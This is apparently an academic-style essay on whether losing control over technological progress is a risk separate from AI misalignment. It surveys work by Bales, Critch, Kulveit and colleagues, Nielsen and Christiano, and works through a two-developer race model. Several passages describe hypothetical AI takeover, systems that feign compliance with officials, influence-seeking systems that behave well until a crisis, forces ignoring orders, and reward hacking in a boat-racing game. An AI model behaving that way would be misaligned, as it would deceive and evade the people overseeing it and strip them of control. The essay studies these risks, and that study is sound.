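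Chin and colleagues don't apply their framework to technological progress, but they name technology as one of seven domains for further work, along with politics, law, state finances, markets, science and morals. They also leave for later the situations that game theory studies, in which several entities react to one another. Case B involves both technology and such reactions, so their framework can describe what the developers lack but doesn't yet explain why they lack it.

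### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Losing control also means losing power, and philosophers have long distinguished between kinds of power. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) uses their distinctions to examine what would happen to people if AI systems seized power. Power *over* someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, while power *to* do something is a capacity to act. Illegitimate power over someone always disempowers them, but one person can gain power to act without anyone else losing it. For example, curing cancer would give both the researcher and the patients more power to act.

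From this Bales derives three forms of disempowerment:

- **Domination** is being subject to someone's illegitimate power. A basketball coach has power over the players, but doesn't dominate them if they consent and the coach uses it for their benefit.
- **Incapacitation** is losing the capacity to build a good life, for example by losing access to food, shelter or social connections.
- **Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

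Humanity can have no say in most of what happens even if nobody is incapacitated. Bales imagines people who keep control of the Earth and flourish there while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy to build a civilisation of their own. Bales leaves somewhat open whether that is bad enough to be called "disempowerment".

Disenfranchisement is the closest of the three to losing control over technological progress, but the two differ. In Bales's account, humanity keeps its influence as long as some process with people at its centre shapes civilisation, even if that process is the whims of a single dictator. The owner in case D is such a dictator, at least over technology, so humanity is not disenfranchised there, even though nearly everyone has lost any say. Bales recognises the danger that a group might use AI to disempower everyone else, but treats it separately from a takeover by AI.

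Case B is harder to classify. In full disenfranchisement, AI systems rather than people play the key role in how society develops, and that hasn't happened in case B. But Bales also says that humanity is disenfranchised "to the extent that humans lack influence over civilisation's shape", and the developers do lack influence over the pace. Bales mentions two other routes to disenfranchisement that don't require a seizure of power. The spread of AI could make the world too complex for people to understand and shape, or many systems with modest goals might together push people aside without any system aiming to. Bales sets aside both routes and the question of how likely a takeover is, but expresses scepticism about the more extreme predictions.

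### When control is not worth having

More control is not always better. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is very different from a democracy losing it. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem*, objects that writers such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell treat having as much control over AI as possible as good and losing it as bad. People value some forms of control, such as self-control, and condemn others, such as a slave owner's control over slaves. Nyholm's "new control problem" is to work out when complete control over robots and AI is clearly good and when there is something ethically wrong with wanting it. According to Chin and colleagues, the philosopher Vacek replied that people should have considerable but limited control.

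Nyholm's question is about machines, but it is at least as pressing for technological progress, because whoever sets the pace or direction of technology sets it for other people too. If one company could decide which medicines the world develops, the development of medicines would be under someone's control, but most people would still have lost something.

Giving up some control can also increase control overall. Chin and colleagues describe a "control paradox", due to Di Nucci, in which an organisation has to let go of details to achieve its larger aims. A firm that dictates every step to its researchers may stop them from finding the best solution. Gradual disempowerment is a slow decline of human influence as AI replaces human participation. The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that handing decisions to aligned systems might increase people's "effective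 control of the situation", and that refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. This argument depends on the systems being aligned and on people still being able to tell whether they are, which the officials in case C cannot do.

### Structural risk

None of this explains why competent people with good intentions would end up without control, but writers on structural risk have tried to explain it. In 2019 most analysts divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents (a system behaving in unintended ways). Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division draws attention to the last step before the harm, and so to the person or machine that took it. Earlier steps may offer better opportunities to intervene.

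Their historical example is the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause it, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered. If they did matter, a technology contributed to a catastrophe while working as intended and without anyone misusing it.

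Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a "structural perspective" on how AI changes people's circumstances and incentives, and how those in turn affect decisions about AI. For example, AI might help a state locate its rival's nuclear submarines and missiles. The rival might then feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, for fear of losing the ability to strike back, and this could start a war in which no AI system takes part.

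Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the opposite direction, in which incentives affect AI, with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. They report that the car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside its competitors, and were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. Early commentators had blamed the car's vision system. Chin and colleagues use the same crash as an example of a failure in the control loop, since the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but didn't correctly classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. The accounts are compatible, because Chin and colleagues explain what went wrong in the car, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain why the company was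 running it without that brake.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also suggest recognising a structural problem by asking whether the risk would fall much if one person or organisation behaved differently. They compare such problems to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Case B fits well, since one developer's decision to slow down barely changes the pace. Domestic regulators can sometimes change the incentives for everyone at once. This is harder between countries because no legitimate authority stands above them, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that countries have managed it, for example with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

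Other writers soon began to use "structural risk" for a class of risks. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, was an attempt to correct this. In the post, structure is primarily a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural, but one can ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk and how much changing them would help.

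The post describes two groups of risks from this perspective, both of which overlap with accidents and misuse. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as companies trading safety for performance, or competent and well-meaning people handing control to AI systems step by step because they would otherwise fall behind. The second is dangers that may not look like AI risks but that AI makes worse. One example is directly about pace, because AI could speed up risky areas of science such as biotechnology, and the results could then reach people who want to do harm.

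Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, went further and asked people to stop dividing risks into accidents and misuse without caveats. In his view, "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world, and almost nobody wants that. He expects somewhat selfish people to accept a risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. Krueger thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". He recommends the *Clarifications* post as a primer, although his estimate is the sort of claim the post rules out.

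Rohin Shah replied to Krueger that the new term, "structural", makes it sound as if nobody in particular did anything wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep the distinction between an AI that does what its designers intended and one that does what they never wanted, but agreed that accident and misuse don't cover everything. If two countries at war both use advanced AI and humanity dies in the crossfire, the systems may have done as they were told, and neither country was necessarily a "bad actor".

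A later commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, apparently one of its authors, had come to think that the idea of structural risk mostly adds "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". In the commenter's view, things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, often all three, and it is enough to keep this in mind. One could call a risk structural when its cause is mostly incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" means.

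Structural risk is still used as a category. Chin and colleagues list it with misuse and misalignment as common categories, citing a 2025 paper by Shah and others at Google DeepMind. Since most writers tie loss of control to misalignment, someone working from such a list could easily file case B under structural risk and never think of it as a question of control.

The commenter's doubt is a good reason not to define the wider loss of control as a structural risk. "Structural" describes how a harm comes about, while "loss of control" describes what people can no longer do. Incentives cause case B, but the owner in case D might take control of technology out of ambition. Conversely, cheap surveillance may erode privacy through incentives alone without making technology harder to steer.

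### A working definition

The following definition combines these ideas, although none of the writers above proposed it:

> A group controls technological progress to the degree that it can form a goal for the pace or direction of that progress, see where development is heading, and change the outcome in time by changing its goal.

Forming a goal and seeing where development is heading correspond to what Chin and colleagues call goal-setting and sensing. To see where development is heading, a group only has to notice a development early enough to respond to it. It doesn't have to predict inventions, which hardly anyone can do.

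The last condition is that the outcome would have been different if the group had wanted something else. This excludes people who merely like what is going to happen anyway. If nobody can slow AI down, an enthusiast who wants it to advance as fast as possible gets what he wants but has no control over it. By the same condition, if a different goal would have changed the outcome, the society that stopped trying to steer technology had control but failed to use it.

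The words "in time" make control depend on the pace of progress. Suppose a group needs one year to notice a dangerous line of research, two years to agree on a response and one year to enforce it, for a total of four years. If the research takes ten years to get from the first visible signs to a point of no return, the group has six years to spare. If research becomes three times as fast, the ten years shrink to three years and four months, and the group acts too late. It has then lost control even though it has all the powers it had before. It could regain control by cutting its response time to three years, perhaps with the help of AI.

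The ozone case meets all three conditions, at least for one class of chemicals. The four test cases give more mixed results:

| Case | Group | Can it form a goal? | Can it see where development is heading? | Can it change the outcome in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The society around the operator | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| B | One developer | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | All the developers together | Not without a way to agree | Yes | Yes, if they agreed |
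| C | The officials | Yes, at first | No | They cannot tell |
| D | The owner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | Everyone else | Yes | Perhaps | No |

Case A may not affect control over technological progress. If a single office assistant copies itself to an outside computer, its operator has a problem, but technology continues as before. Control over progress is affected if the runaway agents carry out the research that determines what comes next, or if they can defeat attempts to slow progress.

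In case B, each developer wants everyone to slow down, but none can commit the others to it, so they share a wish but not a goal. A government with authority over all of them could form that goal on their behalf, so it might have the control they lack. If the developers are in rival countries, their governments face the same difficulty.

In Case C, whether the officials still have control depends on what happens when they change their minds. Suppose they instruct the AI system to favour malaria research over cancer research. If it does so faithfully, the direction of research still follows their goal, and they have kept a good deal of control even though they no longer check individual projects. If it only appears to comply, they have none. They can't easily tell which is happening, because they can't follow the system's reasoning. After enough years of approving whatever it recommends, they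 may also have no goals of their own left to test it with.

The definition still has two weaknesses. First, it doesn't say which group should have control. This matters in Case D, where "humanity" controls technology only in the sense that one of its members does. Second, a group that lacks control doesn't always have grounds to complain of a loss. A village has never set the pace of world technology, and nobody thinks this is a catastrophe. Deciding whose control matters requires a view about who is entitled to it, and Nyholm's question suggests that a description of abilities can't supply one.

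The definition also lacks a baseline. Whether a group is losing control depends on what its position is compared with. A country that could once have delayed a technology by ten years and can now delay it by five has lost control compared with its own past. If a treaty would let it delay the technology by twenty years, it also has far less control than it could have. A country that could never have delayed the technology at all may badly need control without having lost any. Chin and colleagues note that some writers object to the whole idea of loss of control on the grounds that people cannot lose what they never had.

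## The view that it is a separate risk

Losing control over technological progress is a separate risk from AI misbehaviour if it could happen even when every AI system did exactly as instructed. This seems to happen in case B, where the developers race although they would all rather slow down. Putting numbers on their choices makes it easier to see why they race and which assumptions the argument needs.

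### A race between two developers

Suppose two AI developers, Alder and Birch, each choose whether to develop new systems slowly or fast. The payoffs below are illustrative and reflect everything a developer cares about, including profit and safety, with higher numbers being better. Each cell gives Alder's payoff, then Birch's.

| | Birch goes slowly | Birch goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder goes slowly** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
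| **Alder goes fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Birch goes slowly, Alder gets 3 for going slowly and 4 for going fast. If Birch goes fast, Alder gets 1 for going slowly and 2 for going fast. Alder therefore gains a point by going fast whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. Both go fast and get 2, although each would prefer the 3 they would get if both went slowly.

Neither developer has lost control of an AI system, and more obedient systems would not help. If Alder asked a perfectly obedient AI adviser what to do, the honest answer would be to go fast, because that is better for Alder whatever the other developer does. Better foresight would not help either, since both developers can already see where the race leads. AI might change the outcome by helping them reach an agreement, but that is different from following each developer's instructions.

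Repetition can make a difference. Developers face this choice again with each generation of models, so each could go slowly for as long as the other does, and go fast forever after the other breaks the pattern. Breaking it earns 4 once and then 2 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. If *p* is the chance that there will be another round, going slowly is at least as good when

3 ÷ (1 − p) ≥ 4 + 2p ÷ (1 − p)

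which simplifies to p ≥ 1/2. This assumes that each developer notices immediately when the other speeds up. If it takes two rounds to notice, the condition becomes p² ≥ 1/2, so *p* has to be at least about 0.71.

Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a developer who expects the other to race still does better by racing. Repetition helps least when the developers think the next round might settle the race for good, since *p* is then low.

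A verified agreement is more reliable. Suppose each developer promises to go slowly only while the other does, and inspectors can see at once if either speeds up. Neither can then gain a lead by cheating, so either both go slowly and get 3 points each, or both go fast and get 2 each, and both prefer 3. A fine of more than one point for going fast would also work, but someone would need the authority to collect it.

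The argument depends on the order of the payoffs. If each developer got 0 instead of 2 when both went fast, a developer facing a fast rival would rather slow down alone and get 1. Each would still prefer that the other slowed down, but neither would be bound to race. The developers are trapped only if they think a race is bad but falling behind is worse.

### Processes that survive a change of participants

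*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) considers whole economies, where it may be unclear who would have to agree, unlike in the case of two developers. "Multipolar" means having several powerful actors. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to continue regardless of which participants carry out which steps.

Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the route, and different people may be in front at different times. The definition requires only that the roles matter more than who fills them, not that someone replaces every participant who leaves. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that the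 structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies, regulators or unions, may explain an outcome better than the behaviour of particular firms.

Such a process still often survives because one participant replaces another. If Alder left the race, its customers, investors and engineers could move to Birch. Critch counts a "race to the bottom" on safety as one of these processes, because a company that keeps to its standards falls behind. But the post also mentions policy research that found historical precedents for races to the top, in which competition raises standards.

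A robust process probably has a control loop that keeps it going, and in an economy, competition can be that loop. Competition rewards faster ways of producing things and eliminates slower ones, which may eventually include human labour. The first version of Critch's "production web" scenario shows how this might happen.

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language and planning. Rival companies use it to build software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can run their staff directly.
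2. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.
3. The most automated companies, in sectors such as construction, materials and utilities, trade more and more with one another. Along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, they form a web that needs nothing from companies outside it.
4. One of these companies develops a version that can do software engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of the companies.
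5. Banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies have harmed anyone.
6. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people are sure that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them.
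7. The companies use up or destroy resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland, and humanity dies out.

The roles differ in other versions. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate instead of dropping out, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries must loosen their rules too or fall behind. These governments are in the same position as Alder and Birch. A government with authority over both developers could fine them for going fast, but it has less reason to if they can move to a country that won't fine them.

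All the versions end in extinction, but Critch invented them, so the shared ending is not evidence that the details would matter as little in a real economy. One reviewer praised the post highly but objected that it assumes markets are efficient. Large companies can remain inefficient for a long time, and customers may resist automation. A slow company is under less pressure to speed up the longer it can survive.

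The scenario also involves some misaligned AI. The companies are supposed to maximise production, but Critch describes their true objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters produced by training, and people later discover that these objectives are misaligned with human survival. Steps 1 to 5 could happen without any system disobeying, but steps 6 and 7 need systems that pursue something nobody wanted, which is one reason critics reply that the problem is misalignment. However, people may have lost control over technological progress by step 5, when the software is already improving itself and regulators can no longer see what the companies are doing well enough to intervene in time.

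Critch thinks such a disaster can usefully be described either as the combined result of many agents' actions or as the result of competitive pressure. The first description suggests giving every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside, and the second suggests reducing the pressure. Reducing the pressure may sometimes be easier, as in the restaurant example, where persuading one hungry person to stay behind while everyone else goes to dinner can be harder than persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else.

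### Why institutions have served people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why economies, cultures and states have served people as well as they have. People influence these institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions have also needed people's labour, taxes and cooperation, and so have had reasons to keep them fairly healthy, educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues think this need is easy to overlook because it has always existed. If AI systems can do what people do, institutions will need people less, and people's deliberate influence may weaken too.

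**The economy.** Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century. People can reliably buy coffee because they have money, which most of them have because they can do useful work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. AI might compete with people at nearly all mental work, including the work they would otherwise have moved to.

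Companies that keep people in charge of every decision would then be slower and more expensive than their rivals. Even expecting automation could speed it up, because people would have less reason to train for jobs that may disappear. Wages might not give much warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

In the milder outcome, people remain rich through investments or state payments but direct a shrinking part of the economy. Owning capital may not protect them for long. England's landed aristocrats were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began, and they still lost power to entrepreneurs. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities.

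**Culture.** Beliefs, customs and art have always needed people to pass them on. Harmful ones could spread, but a custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. AI systems can now create cultural works and may increasingly choose and spread them, so an idea could spread widely without being good for any human community. People slowly learned to recognise spam, but new ideas might appear faster than people can learn to resist the harmful ones.

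Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could later take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. This is evidence that a cultural pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily. But people also spread Sydney because they found it fascinating, so the example doesn't show that a cultural pattern can spread without people.

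Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Officials can use their discretion, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that abuses its people too badly risks a revolt. AI systems could produce the taxable income, run the administration and staff the security forces. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws and advise on them, and citizens could put little pressure on the government by withholding their taxes or labour.

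The closest historical comparison is with "rentier states", which rely mainly on income such as oil revenue. They tax their citizens less, so those citizens are less involved in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

### How the three reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state and public opinion might not correct an economy that stopped serving people, because institutions can influence each other for the worse as easily as for the better. Companies influence the state through lobbying and donations, and culture through advertising and ownership of the media. The state sets the rules of the economy and influences culture through schools, censorship and funding. Culture affects how people vote, what they buy and which jobs they are willing to do. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to sway both governments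 and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI could do so in the same ways, and would have more money to spend on it as the replacement went on.

Attempts to fix one institution can also weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This protects people from poverty, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If the government restricts AI-made propaganda, it gains power over what citizens read. Giving voters more direct power might keep the government in check, but it would leave policy more exposed to whatever is manipulating the voters.

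Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can drift away from human interests even if no AI system seizes power or disobeys, and each one achieves the goals that someone gave it. A company's AI may cut costs and a ministry's AI may raise revenue, both as instructed, without anyone having asked either to keep people influential.

Much of the argument's evidence is about the past, while most of its steps about AI rest on reasoning:

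| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Economies have depended on human work and spending | US statistics |
| States that depend less on their citizens tend to be less responsive to them | Historical research, especially on rentier states |
| Customs that ruin their communities tend to disappear | A theory of cultural evolution |
| Power in one institution can buy power in another | Historical cases, such as tobacco |
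| AI will replace most human participation in all three | Reasoning from incentives and current trends |
| Institutions will then stop serving people | Mostly analogy with rentier states |
| People will be unable to reverse the change | Reasoning about how the institutions reinforce one another |

The statistics show that economies have needed people, but not that institutions have served people because of this need. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them well, perhaps because they vote. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy. These cases suggest that people can keep their deliberate influence over institutions after losing some economic importance, although in both cases most of the surrounding society still works and pays taxes. Nobody has observed a society in which hardly anyone does. Kulveit and colleagues' open research problems include how to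 measure the decline in people's influence and at what point it would become critical.

### The power that technology confers

Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that an entirely obedient but extraordinarily powerful AI could do great damage if it served a dictator or a doomsday cult. This argument doesn't depend on a race or on institutions that have stopped needing people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about an apocalypse in the 1990s, and one historian reports that police found enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens, but an obedient superintelligence could give such a group the competence it lacked.

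Nielsen worries that science may eventually discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most or all of humanity. Nobody knows of one today, and Nielsen accepts that people who disagree about whether one exists rely mostly on intuition. If one exists, AI that speeds up science could lead to its discovery sooner. Some critics doubt that AI would speed up science very much, since experiments and observations take time however clever the scientist is. Nielsen expects AI to remove many of these bottlenecks and then run into new ones.

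The direction of technological progress matters to this argument as well as the pace, because the same weapon can be more or less dangerous depending on what people develop first. Nielsen gives the example of an effective missile shield, which could arrive before or after many countries have long-range missiles.

Nielsen also argues that alignment research may make matters worse by bringing dangerous capabilities closer. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. RLHF made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots, which were often offensive. This helped ChatGPT become one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history, and its success helped start a well-funded race towards superintelligence. In Nielsen's view, alignment is mostly "market-supplied safety", which companies will pay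 for anyway because customers want well-behaved systems. Companies have much less reason to pay for safety that customers don't buy, such as preventing dangerous technologies from spreading.

The example of the two developers shows how this could work. Suppose their systems are still unreliable, and failures reduce the payoff for going fast by 1.5 points. Going fast now yields 2.5 against a slow rival and 0.5 against a fast one, while going slowly still yields 3 and 1, so both developers go slowly and get 3. A new alignment method then eliminates the failures, which restores the original payoffs. Both developers now go fast and get 2, so they are worse off even though every AI system behaves better than before.

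This shows that better alignment can speed up a race, but not that it has done so. The history of RLHF is some evidence that it has, but it is a single case, and another method might have made chatbots acceptable to the public soon afterwards. Nielsen doesn't estimate how much time RLHF saved, and hopes to be wrong about the harm that alignment research has done. Nielsen still considers alignment useful as a subsidiary goal, much as a swimmer needs strong arms but won't win races by training nothing else. Steven Byrnes objected that if a single superintelligence is going to dominate the world, its alignment matters most. Nielsen replied that alignment research has probably hastened progress towards such a system while making it less likely that only one will dominate.

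Obedient AI can be dangerous without people losing control over technological progress. Nielsen calls the timing of superintelligence "something we are collectively deciding". Nielsen also notes that scientists working towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, publicly abandoned the work after concluding that such bacteria might spread unchecked and cause mass extinctions. People can therefore still stop a line of research, at least when researchers are pursuing it out of curiosity rather than for profit.

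### Pace, direction and human influence

The two-developer example is the clearest proof that developers can control their AI systems without controlling technological progress. If developers have payoffs like Alder's and Birch's, and no way to hold each other to an agreement, they cannot slow down however obedient their systems are. Whether real developers have such payoffs is an empirical question that can't be settled by the example. The example also doesn't show that Alder and Birch have lost any control, since they were racing from the start.

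The example is about the pace of progress, but the same numbers could describe its direction. Suppose each developer would prefer that they both build defences against engineered diseases before more powerful general systems, but whichever builds the general systems first takes the other's customers. Each would then put off the defences, and technology would develop in an order that neither wanted.

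In Critch's scenarios, removing or reforming one participant may not be enough, though this holds only if competition is as fierce as he assumes. The scenarios are mainly about who runs the economy, but the companies in them also develop the software that makes them faster, so people lose influence over production and technology at about the same time.

*Gradual Disempowerment* is about human influence in general. Kulveit and colleagues say that similar arguments could apply to research, but they don't develop one. The missing step is probably that research depends on money and votes. Companies develop medicines that someone will pay for, and governments fund research that their voters support. If AI-run companies did most of the spending, more research might go into computing and less into medicine, and people would have lost influence over the direction of technology. The paper says less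 about pace, though its survey of related work quotes a 2023 paper by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which humans fail to agree on when and how much to slow technological progress.

People could also keep control over the pace of progress and still lose influence in general. Suppose governments agreed to freeze AI capabilities once systems could do most jobs, and the freeze held. Companies could keep replacing workers with existing systems, and states could come to need their citizens less each year. Conversely, two developers in rival countries might be unable to slow down even while people still do nearly all the work and elections still decide who governs.

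## The view that it is misalignment under another name

In *Position*, the conference version of their argument, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) contrast gradual disempowerment with the abrupt takeovers that AI safety researchers usually discuss. Some critics reject the contrast. They accept that people could slowly lose influence as AI replaces them, but they doubt that this would happen if AI systems did what people wanted, so they think misalignment must be involved. Some think it occurs at the end, when the loss becomes permanent, and others think it causes the dangerous part of the process. Another argument is that researchers should prioritise alignment because, if they solved it, AI could help people deal with everything else.

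### What makes the loss permanent

Companies and bureaucracies were pushing people aside long before AI, so some critics see little new in most of the process. AI changes the process at the end, when institutions remove the last people from their decisions. Until then, people can still refuse to cooperate or vote for a change of course. Afterwards, the critics argue, people stay powerless only if the AI systems in charge neither serve them nor give way to them, which would be an ordinary alignment failure.

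An AI system is called corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, says such a system acts like a component of a larger agent rather than an agent in its own right. The commenter admits that corrigibility is still a concept, far from a technical plan, but thinks research on it would "pretty directly address the disempowerment problem". A reply points out that Kulveit and colleagues disagree, and that it is hard to tell why. They may doubt that everyone would get an AI system aligned to them, even if making one cost nothing extra, or they may expect people to lose influence even if everyone had one.

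The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the point of no return on the podcast AXRP (2021). He imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees" and eventually being unable to undo this, because they would have no other options and the AI systems could clearly stop them.

Only the second reason involves AI systems that resist. Suppose a country's hospitals, farms and power stations run on AI systems that would all shut down if the government ordered it. If nobody else knows how to do the work, shutting them down would kill a large part of the population, so the government never gives the order. The country can't go back to running without these systems, even though they are perfectly corrigible. One could reply that an aligned system would have warned the government in time or trained human replacements. But that requires more than corrigibility, since a system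 can accept every correction without ever volunteering advice.

Corrigibility also leaves open who can correct the systems. In case D, the company or state that owns them can correct them at any time, but nobody else can. In case B, each of the racing developers can correct only its own systems. The argument about the last step therefore works only for a world in which AI systems resist everyone.

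Mowshowitz himself rejects the view that gradual disempowerment is misalignment under another name. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* places it in "Phase 2", which people will face only if they get through "Phase 1" by solving alignment and preventing catastrophic misuse.

### Christiano's slow catastrophe

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow catastrophe and a sudden one. Christiano considers them the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment". An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants.

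The slow catastrophe comes from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try out many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is no help in working out whether voting for Alice would bring about the society Bob wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, because it can search through a huge number of strategies, so it widens the gap between the two kinds of goal. Christiano expects roughly the following to happen:

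1. People give AI systems measurable targets that stand in for what they care about, such as profit for value to consumers, or fewer complaints for public safety.
2. For a while this works, and people really do get richer.
3. The targets and their purposes come apart. Companies make profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces hide their failures and suppress complaints. Investors try to use their profits to change the world, and their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have.
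4. People notice the problems and improve the targets, until the whole arrangement is too complex for human reasoning. Repairing it then takes trial and error as well, with a measurable target of its own.
5. Millions of systems pursuing simple goals end up working against any large attempt at repair. Some states may "put on the brakes", but they quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because the early stages look much like corporate lobbying. By the end, people can no longer really influence where their society is going, which would include the pace and direction of its technology.

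In the sudden catastrophe, training happens to produce systems that seek influence. They behave well at first because good behaviour is the best way to gain influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes many of them to fail at once, when people depend on them too heavily to recover. The catastrophe could also happen without visible destruction. For example, military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

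The sudden catastrophe clearly involves misalignment, but the slow one is harder to classify because its AI systems pursue the targets people gave them. The same problem arises without AI in a well-known story about Soviet nail factories, which made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded quantity and giant, useless ones when planners rewarded weight. AI systems exploit targets in similar ways. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game that also awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent hit the same three targets repeatedly and never finished the race. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but it scored more points than it could have by racing properly.

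The boat agent was misaligned because its developers wanted it to race. In Christiano's slow catastrophe, whether an AI system is misaligned depends on what the company using it wanted. A system that manipulates customers is misaligned if the company wanted them to be satisfied. If the company only ever wanted profit, the same system may be doing exactly what the company intended, so Christiano's framing fits this case much less well.

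### Racing as a cause of misalignment

People who think the underlying problem is misalignment can still accept that competition matters. A developer that fears its rivals has less time to find where a system's target differs from its intended purpose, and more reason to release a system that only looks well behaved. It may also give its systems more ambitious tasks with less supervision, and acquiring power is more useful for ambitious tasks. On this view, a race and a rogue AI are separate hazards, but the race is dangerous largely because it makes a rogue AI more likely.

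In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano treated such conditions as making the risk worse. He agreed with an audience member that people would understand AI systems better if there were fewer of them and more human labour went into each deployment. But he thought some risk would remain even without almost all of the aggravating factors he described.

Whether this explains case B depends on why the developers would rather slow down. In the earlier example, Alder and Birch each got 3 points if both went slowly and 2 if both went fast. Suppose they would each have got 4 by going fast if the rush had not led them to release misaligned systems. A perfect alignment method would then raise the payoff when both go fast from 2 to 4, so neither developer would want to slow down and the dilemma would be gone.

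Now suppose misaligned systems account for only half a point of the damage, and the rest comes from obedient systems, for example because new weapons arrive before anyone develops defences against them. Perfect alignment raises the payoff for racing to 2.5, which is still less than 3. Alder and Birch keep racing and keep wishing they could both stop. With these payoffs, alignment removes the dilemma only if misalignment lowers each developer's payoff by more than one point.

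Even a disaster that involves misaligned systems may also depend on the race between developers. If developers would never have released those systems without pressure from rivals, then removing either the misalignment or the pressure would have prevented the disaster. Calling it a misalignment problem names only one of two necessary causes. That may be reasonable if misalignment is the easier one to fix, but it is a judgement about what to work on and doesn't show that the two causes are the same.

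### Asking an aligned AI what to do

Kulveit and colleagues discussed the argument about priorities with readers online. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that gradual disempowerment was plausible if developers could align individual AI systems with their own intentions at little extra cost. He expected that people would ask such systems where different ways of governing AI would lead, and would do something else if the answer was total human disempowerment.

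Shareholders, board members and officials all want to keep their own power, and Greenblatt expects this to be enough for at least some humans to keep most of it, even if they aren't public-spirited and don't reach an agreement. Christiano had made a related argument in reply to Critch. As another participant summarised it, if AI chief executives were aligned with their human shareholders, they would recognise that things were going badly for people in the long term and coordinate to avoid it.

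Another participant described, without endorsing it, a possible implication for research. An aligned AI that matches people at everything can solve the slower problems for them, or at least warn them to stop until someone has a solution. If it can do neither, then people can't either, and they would do better to work on something more tractable. By this argument, researchers who treat the loss of control over technological progress as a separate category are spending time on a problem that alignment would solve or that nobody can.

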